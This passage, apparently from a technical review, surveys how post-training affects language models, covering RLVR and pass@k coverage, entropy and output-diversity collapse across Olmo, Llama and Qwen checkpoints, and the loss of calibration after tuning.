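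Promotions of unlikely tokens could still matter, even though they are rare. If a long DAPO response has 300 strongly changed positions and 5% of them are such promotions, that is 15 tokens, and the cross-sampling results show that a few tokens can have a large effect. The Qwen team acknowledge this possibility and note that the stronger of their trained models promoted unlikely tokens more often.

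A response can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. If the base model gives each of 38 decisive tokens a probability of 0.2, it would generate all 38 about three times in 10²⁷ attempts. Other responses may also be correct, however, and repeated sampling can estimate how often the base model would find any correct response.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, then

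pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models outperformed base models at small k, but that base models overtook them as k increased. Their mathematics experiments compared RLVR models with the actual base models, while their coding and image experiments started from instruction-tuned models. The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and tested on held-out problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark.

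| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together because training may raise accuracy on problems the base model already solves fairly often while eliminating its rare successes on others. For example, a base model might solve one of two test problems 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 across the two problems rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

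On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given many attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's responses high probability compared with its own responses, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that the base model's abilities limit what current RLVR can achieve.

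ProRL (2025), which introduced NVIDIA's recipe for much longer reinforcement learning, reported tasks that the starting model never solved, however often it was sampled, but that the trained model solved every time. This seemed to be a counterexample, but the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The result is therefore evidence about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a reasoning model, and only indirect evidence about what a base model contains.

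*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't easily explain the imbalance. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, however, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

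A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so the failures don't prove that success is impossible. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible response some probability above zero. In practice, it matters whether a correct response is likely enough for anyone to find it.

This makes the line between a new ability and a more reliable old one less clear than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how improving existing steps can bring long problems within reach. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. No single step is new, but users see the model solve problems it almost never solved before.

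Later experiments also weaken the case that falling coverage means a model has gained no new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that RLVR typically samples only a few responses per problem. If one in eight is correct, the estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. They also found that some problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

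They then trained only on problems with no correct response among the eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model, but barely changed coverage on two larger tests. The training recipe therefore seems to cause at least part of the loss of coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the loss to problems the base model rarely solves, where the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a rare correct one.

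Whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills depends on the task and on earlier training:

- *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual mathematical skills but limited success in combining them, and accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problem solving to chains of three to five parts, but only if SFT had already included some two-part examples.
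- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models went on to handle more numbers and forms of expression that they hadn't met in training.

For the models in these studies, the evidence favours a modest version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Standard RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones, but it can also enable models to solve a few new problems. Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they don't show the limits of larger efforts. In one of the Qwen team's runs, a 32B model stayed at about 57–60% on the 2024 AIME for 100 steps and then climbed above 70%, an improvement that a shorter run would have missed.

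Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's reasoning can widen the range of problems a model solves more readily than reinforcement learning can. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek R1 stayed well above its base at every number of samples per problem they tested. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the Minerva mathematics test, the SFT model gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. SFT usually changes more tokens than reinforcement learning, but here it kept more of the base model's successes.

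A KL penalty doesn't necessarily protect rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower than without it. This is only one setting, and it isn't clear why the penalty made pass@128 worse. It may fail to help because losing a rare solution can change the KL divergence very little. Suppose a model uses the only correct method for a problem 1% of the time, and training removes that method while leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. KL(trained ‖ starting) is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts falls from 92% to zero.

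## Loss of entropy and output diversity

The loss of rare solutions to mathematics problems is part of a wider loss of variety. Given the same prompt many times, a post-trained model usually produces less varied responses than its base model, whether the task is an arithmetic problem, a news summary or a short story. Researchers call this diversity collapse. It is relevant to human dispositions because people differ from one another, and a base model learns from text by many of them. You can't detect it from a KL figure alone, since a model can move away from its base by becoming either more or less varied.

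### Entropy and the branching factor

The entropy of a distribution P is

H(P) = −Σ P(y) × ln P(y)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. In the three-token example, the base model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 nats, and the tuned model's 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. By this measure, post-training cut the effective number of choices from 2.8 to 1.5.

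Entropy is calculated from one model at a time, so two models can have the same entropy but different output distributions. If post-training had only swapped the probabilities of "yes" and "maybe", the entropy would still be 1.03 nats, but the KL divergence would be 0.27 nats.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to whole responses. Their branching factor is

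B = exp(entropy of the response ÷ number of tokens)

At an average position, the base model has effectively 2.8 choices and the tuned model has 1.5. Such small differences compound quickly. Over ten positions, the base model has about 30,000 effective responses, while the tuned model has roughly 50.

### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

A model with high token entropy can still produce outputs that all mean the same thing. "I won't delete the photos" and "The pictures should stay where they are" share few words but mean nearly the same thing, while "Delete the photos" and "Don't delete the photos" differ by one word and mean the opposite. Researchers therefore measure variety of meaning separately, usually with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

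*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B by having each continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The embeddings of the chat model's continuations formed distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual continuations partway through, it returned to one of them. The chat model also had lower token entropy than the base model on a different prompt.

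### The best policy under a KL penalty

If β is the strength of the KL penalty, the distribution that maximizes the average reward minus β × KL(trained ‖ starting) has a simple form:

P*(y) ∝ P_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so r(y) − β ln[P(y)/P_start(y)] must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

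Suppose that "yes" earns a reward of 1 in the three-token example and the other tokens earn nothing.

| β | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.0 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses that the starting model could have produced. With β at 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, a response that scores just 0.01 higher than another would have its relative probability multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Actual training may stop well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a trivial difference in reward could make one response almost certain to be chosen over another.

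Responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, which is why "no" and "maybe" stay at 3 to 2 in every row. In theory, a KL penalty therefore preserves the variety among equally good responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Without the penalty, a model that alternates between ten correct answers gets the same reward as a model that always repeats one of them, so the details of the training process determine which model it produces.

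### Reinforcing what is already likely

Those details mostly favour the repetitive model because, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, training reinforces common correct answers more often than rare ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log-probability, change in logit)

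Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and a logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, a logit changes in proportion to how much better than average the response scored. In the three-token example, raising the base model's logit for "yes" by 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.018 nats, while raising its logit for "maybe" by 0.1 increases the entropy by 0.011 nats. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so the entropy kept falling.

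They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A single curve with two fitted constants described each run:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

In the curve R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy on test problems and H is the average entropy per token on the training prompts. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices, accuracy rises linearly as the number of choices falls, up to a maximum of b − a when only one choice is left. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy would be 22% at 2.8 choices, 35% at 1.5 and 40% at 1. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

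A model can become certain of a wrong answer, so the close fit doesn't mean that lowering entropy by itself raises accuracy. Cui and colleagues note that other research found different entropy patterns with other models and with training on text from other sources, so the relation may not be universal. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but only under conditions that include a perfect average reward for the fully trained model.

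Tests of the covariance formula have given mixed results. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the covariance correlated only weakly with the actual change in entropy, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than developers use. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 runs and found that the formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in predicting the size of the change was 13%. Each change between checkpoints combines many training steps, which may average out the noise that hides the relation at individual steps.

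Clipping can lower entropy, as can the reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that limiting how far training can raise a token's probability (clip-high) lowers entropy, while limiting how far training can reduce it (clip-low) raises entropy. The clip-high limit is proportional to the token's current probability, which helps explain the first result. Under the 28% limit in *DAPO*, a token at 50% can gain 14 percentage points in one batch, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.28.

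Entropy can also fall by chance. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples and gets the same reward for all of them. The average update is zero, but the expected entropy still falls under fairly general conditions. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and sampling luck moves it to 60–40 in one direction or the other. The average over both outcomes is still 50–50, but the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.67 nats either way. Genetic drift is a similar process, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance. A model could therefore lose a less common response even if that response never received a lower reward than the others.

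### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference tuning can further reduce diversity if the people who compare responses prefer familiar writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) both describe research that attributes part of the collapse in diversity to this preference, known as typicality bias.

The formula for the best policy shows how such a bias would work. Suppose raters' judgements add a small bonus of a × ln P_start(y) to each response's reward, so that text the starting model already considered probable scores slightly higher. The best distribution is then proportional to

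P_start(y)^(1 + a/β)

if the responses are otherwise equally good. With a equal to β, this squares every probability before rescaling. In the three-token example, "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.66 and the effective choices fall from 2.8 to 2.3, although no response is better than another. A smaller β makes the same bias more powerful.

Replacing the human raters with models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that model judges also prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

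### Branching factors of Llama models

Yang and colleagues measured the combined result of these pressures in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. They drew 50 responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, sampling at each step from only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The tasks ranged from exam questions and news articles to stories and strings of random characters. Post-trained models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, and in one case the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

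The branching factor also tended to fall over the course of a response in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the preceding text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then started to fall again. Much of the model's certainty late in a response therefore comes from continuing its own earlier text, and post-training mainly determines how low the branching factor starts.

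This gap depends on the sampling settings. On science and mathematics exam questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3 70B base model and 1.28 for its instruction-tuned version. Raising the temperature to 1.0 and allowing any token to be sampled lowered the base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. As in Zhao and colleagues' results for Mistral, post-training had removed many poor continuations that careful sampling would also have avoided.

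Yang and colleagues tested whether the low-entropy responses already existed in the base model, Llama-3 70B. They let it write most of each response, but wherever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor soon fell. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a few words in an assistant's style were enough to produce assistant-like certainty. But the small model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the reduction may come from the design of the experiment.

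They also compared training stages on a story-writing task. In one open set of checkpoints, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%, but in the 13B version SFT reduced it by only 15% and DPO by 26%. These results don't fit an earlier finding, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

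### Diversity through Olmo 3's post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how diversity changes across post-training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. For the Think models, they measured diversity only in the final answers, excluding the reasoning before them.

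Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average pairwise distance between the embeddings of the 16 responses to a prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
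| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models ended with nearly the same output diversity but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The Think model's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, whereas the Instruct model's examples came from a wider range of sources. SFT had already made the Think model's responses similar to one another, so DPO had little diversity left to remove.

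The row for Instruct is harder to interpret because its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base. Relative to that starting point, the Instruct model's SFT stage increased diversity, recovering about 40% of what had been lost. Broader data is a plausible reason, but the two lines also differed in their starting models and in whether the examples contained reasoning. No run changed only the number of teachers, so comparing the two recipes is not a controlled test of the role of data.

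The RL-Zero figure does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Cui and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning from base models. They measured token entropy on the training problems, which can fall without much change in the meaning of final answers. The RL-Zero models also behaved much more like the base model overall than Think did. They got 50–61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base and 93% for Think. Diversity also varied with the kind of reward. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

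Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning diverged most clearly in the story-writing task. Between the base and the final Think model, a measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of distinct stories among the 16 stories dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. A model judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so individual stories improved as they became more alike. On two of the three mathematics tests, wording and meaning both became less varied.

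Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning, to check whether the reasoning format was causing the collapse in diversity. Diversity barely changed on most tasks, but summaries were an exception. On one set of news articles, semantic diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model, although the paper reports no recovery on any task. The summaries also got worse, winning 50% of comparisons with human-written references instead of 98%, so part of the added diversity may have come from poor writing.

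All the models were sampled at temperature 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison consistent, but the low value understates the base model's usual diversity. The recommended settings raised its semantic diversity from 0.323 to 0.368 on average, a small difference compared with the 62% that Think lost at SFT.

### Removing wrong answers or narrowing right ones

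A fall in diversity can be an improvement. If a base model gives eight right answers and eight different wrong ones, a post-trained model that is always right will look less varied, even if it can reach the right answer in just as many ways. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both over all 16 responses and over the correct ones alone.

On GSM8K, the base model's diversity was 0.172 over all responses and 0.135 over correct ones, and the Think model's was 0.051 and 0.050. Discarding the wrong answers shrinks the gap between the models from 0.121 to 0.085, so about 70% of the loss for this pair is real narrowing. The overall shares reported by the study vary widely by task:

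| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (coding) | 38% |
| HumanEval (coding) | under 10% |

The last figure is weak evidence because the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems at least once in 16 attempts, which left few correct programs to compare. Embeddings designed for ordinary sentences may also miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues instead compared the structure of correct MBPP programs, the average difference between two programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

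When a model's outputs really do narrow, combining several answers improves accuracy less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points because that model's answers were nearly all the same.

### Larger models and less varied stories

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger base models write more varied stories, as one might expect because they know more, but that larger instruction-tuned models write less varied ones. They collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Another language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured variety by the entropy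 of the labels.

Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, restored some variety, but never as much as the base model had. For Llama, asking for several stories also stopped variety from declining as model size increased. Prompting therefore explains only part of the loss of variety.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the fine-tuning examples more closely, including their limited range of subjects. In support, they found that diversity fell as a model's fit to such data improved, and that adding examples reduced diversity further. As a remedy, they trained models during pretraining to write a short description of a text before the text itself, then left the choice of description alone during fine-tuning. For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity. Base models can evidently keep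 much of their range of subjects while learning to write like an assistant, but ordinary SFT doesn't encourage this.

### Narrowing and human attitudes

Measures of diversity don't depend on which behavior the model favors. Suppose that in 100 base-model continuations of the disk-space request, the agent asks first in 60, deletes only obvious temporary files in 30 and deletes the largest folders in 10. If post-training changes the split to 98, 1 and 1, the effective number of choices falls from 2.5 to 1.1. It would also fall to 1.1 if the agent deleted the largest folders in 98 continuations and did each of the other two things in 1.

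Some narrowing is expected when a model acquires a stable disposition. An agent that asks before acting 98 times in 100 has a firmer disposition than one that asks 60 times. A single person is also fairly consistent from day to day, while a population holds many views. A strongly narrowed model could therefore still resemble one ordinary, considerate person, but it would no longer represent the range of people whose writing it learned from. Whether it has kept human dispositions depends on whether that means resembling one person or representing the population.

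The loss of diversity looks severe on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value. The Think and Instruct models each lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the effective number of distinct responses fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both. Because such questions have no answer key, Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had lost viewpoints or only stopped rambling. A judge preferred the final models' responses to the base model's more than 90% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad text.

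The loss of diversity looks less drastic when measured by how much responses contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to score pairs of responses for agreement or contradiction, where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's responses had become much more alike in subject and phrasing, but on balance they still contradicted one another slightly. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or plain inconsistency. They point out that how varied a model's responses look doesn't establish whether it still expresses the views that matter. Checking whether views have been lost would require counting the positions in the responses.

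A model's writing can become less varied without its preferences changing to match. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they judged other texts. An attitude that has almost disappeared from a model's responses might still affect how it evaluates what others write.

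## Loss of calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. A model that gives nearly the same answer on every attempt looks certain, whether or not the answer is right.

### Measuring confidence and error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20, and the model is overconfident. Real answers come with many levels of confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, usually ten, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

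ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the same model also gave 100 answers with 60% confidence and got 60 right, the gap in that bin would be zero, and the ECE over all 200 answers would be 0.10.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins. A model can also have an ECE near zero if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. That confidence would be well calibrated but wouldn't help identify mistakes. To measure how well confidence identifies mistakes, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Raising every confidence by the same amount can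 ruin calibration without changing the AUROC.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to its tokens, from statements such as "I am 80% sure", or from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. The same model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another.

### Predicting text and choosing answers

Pretraining rewards calibration because it penalizes exaggerated probabilities. Suppose that in the training text, questions of a certain kind have the answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

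−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61 nats, and rises to 0.76 nats at q = 0.9.

Rewarding correct answers has a different effect. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%, and the model answers A with probability q. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This rises from 0.58 at q = 0.7 to 0.70 at q = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time, even though B is sometimes right. Rewarding preferred answers creates the same incentive if raters prefer A more often than B.

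In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) describe this as the difference between matching the data and maximizing reward. They argue that DPO has a similar effect because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses instead of matching how often each occurs. SFT keeps the pretraining objective, so it should calibrate a model to its examples. But whoever wrote those examples usually knew the answers, so imitating them may teach a model to sound sure of things it doesn't know.

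A tuned model's probabilities therefore describe what the model will output, and no longer predict how a human-written text would continue. If a tuned agent asks before deleting files 98% of the time, that figure doesn't estimate the share of people who would ask or the probability that asking is right. This also affects how to interpret a KL divergence, since a move from 70% to 99% on answer A gives a KL(tuned ‖ base) of 0.31 nats even if the model has learned nothing new about whether A is true.

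The argument about pretraining applies to tokens, but users care about whole answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many responses to each question and used another model to group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

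They reasoned that if a model were 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, making those answers slightly less likely would lower its training loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. But to make this adjustment, the model needs to represent how likely each answer is before it writes the first token. That is plausible for a short answer but much less so for step-by-step reasoning, where the result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

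Nakkiran and colleagues could prove only part of this argument, but their experiments support it. They tested four model families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. A poorly calibrated reasoning model therefore did not necessarily lose its calibration in post-training, because its base model may have been poorly calibrated on the same task.

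### Base and tuned models compared

Early chat models already showed a loss of calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a model trained with Bai and colleagues' RLHF recipe appeared very miscalibrated. OpenAI (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, plotted accuracy against the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

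GPT-4's post-training improved its answers in other ways. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but RLHF brought large gains. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the familiar saying is the wrong answer. A model that accurately predicts what people write can assign high probability to a wrong answer that people often repeat.

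Developers have published little on calibration since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer evidence comes mostly from smaller open models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the format. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities over all four options, so the values aren't comparable with those from studies that count only the chosen answer.

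| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised the error by 0.13, and the template added another 0.03. The increase varied widely between families, and in each family the larger tuned model had the smaller error.

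*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests Olmo 2 7B across its post-training stages on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. It measures confidence both by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens and by asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

| Stage | ECE from token probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
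| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Their plots show that the base model's token probabilities are better calibrated than those of any later checkpoint. The calibration error was already substantial after SFT, so training on rewards can't be the whole explanation. The model's stated confidence became better calibrated over the same stages, perhaps because the model got better at giving a number when asked for one.

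The general pattern has exceptions. Xie, Liu and Yao measured an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 for the tuned model GLM-4 9B on four tasks with fixed answer options, and between 0.14 and 0.32 on three tasks where the model had to write an answer and then judge it.

### Confidence in words

Base models can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still do badly when asked to state their confidence as a number. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in their chat format. These errors are large because the models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were always wrong, but base models evidently still don't turn their token probabilities into accurate statements of confidence.

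Preference tuning can discourage models from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how a reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored answers with different expressions of certainty. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with added emphasis 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Under the usual logistic rule, a response scoring 4.03 would be preferred to one scoring −1.86 more than 99% of the time, so a model trained against this reward model would learn to leave out its doubts. Even at higher sampling temperatures, the language models in the study favoured emphatic expressions over hedged ones.

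A tuned model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the tuned model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher.

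In the MMLU version of this test, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the bias favors any answer placed there. The model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged roughly 200–315% when the options were in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's. Tuned models were so overconfident about the user's answers too that this bias adds to the loss of calibration from post-training but doesn't account for most of it.

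### Calibration under RLVR

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE above 0.3 for every model tested on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. The paper calls these base models, but the starting models it names, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been post-trained. The result shows that models can be badly calibrated before a further round of RLVR, but Nakkiran and colleagues' results are better evidence that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee calibration on reasoning tasks.

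Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE from token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They argue that this fall is misleading because higher accuracy automatically closes part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. They report that a measure restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but by the formula in their paper that measure cannot exceed the ECE, so they must have calculated it differently. The drop in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is easier to interpret, and means that confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

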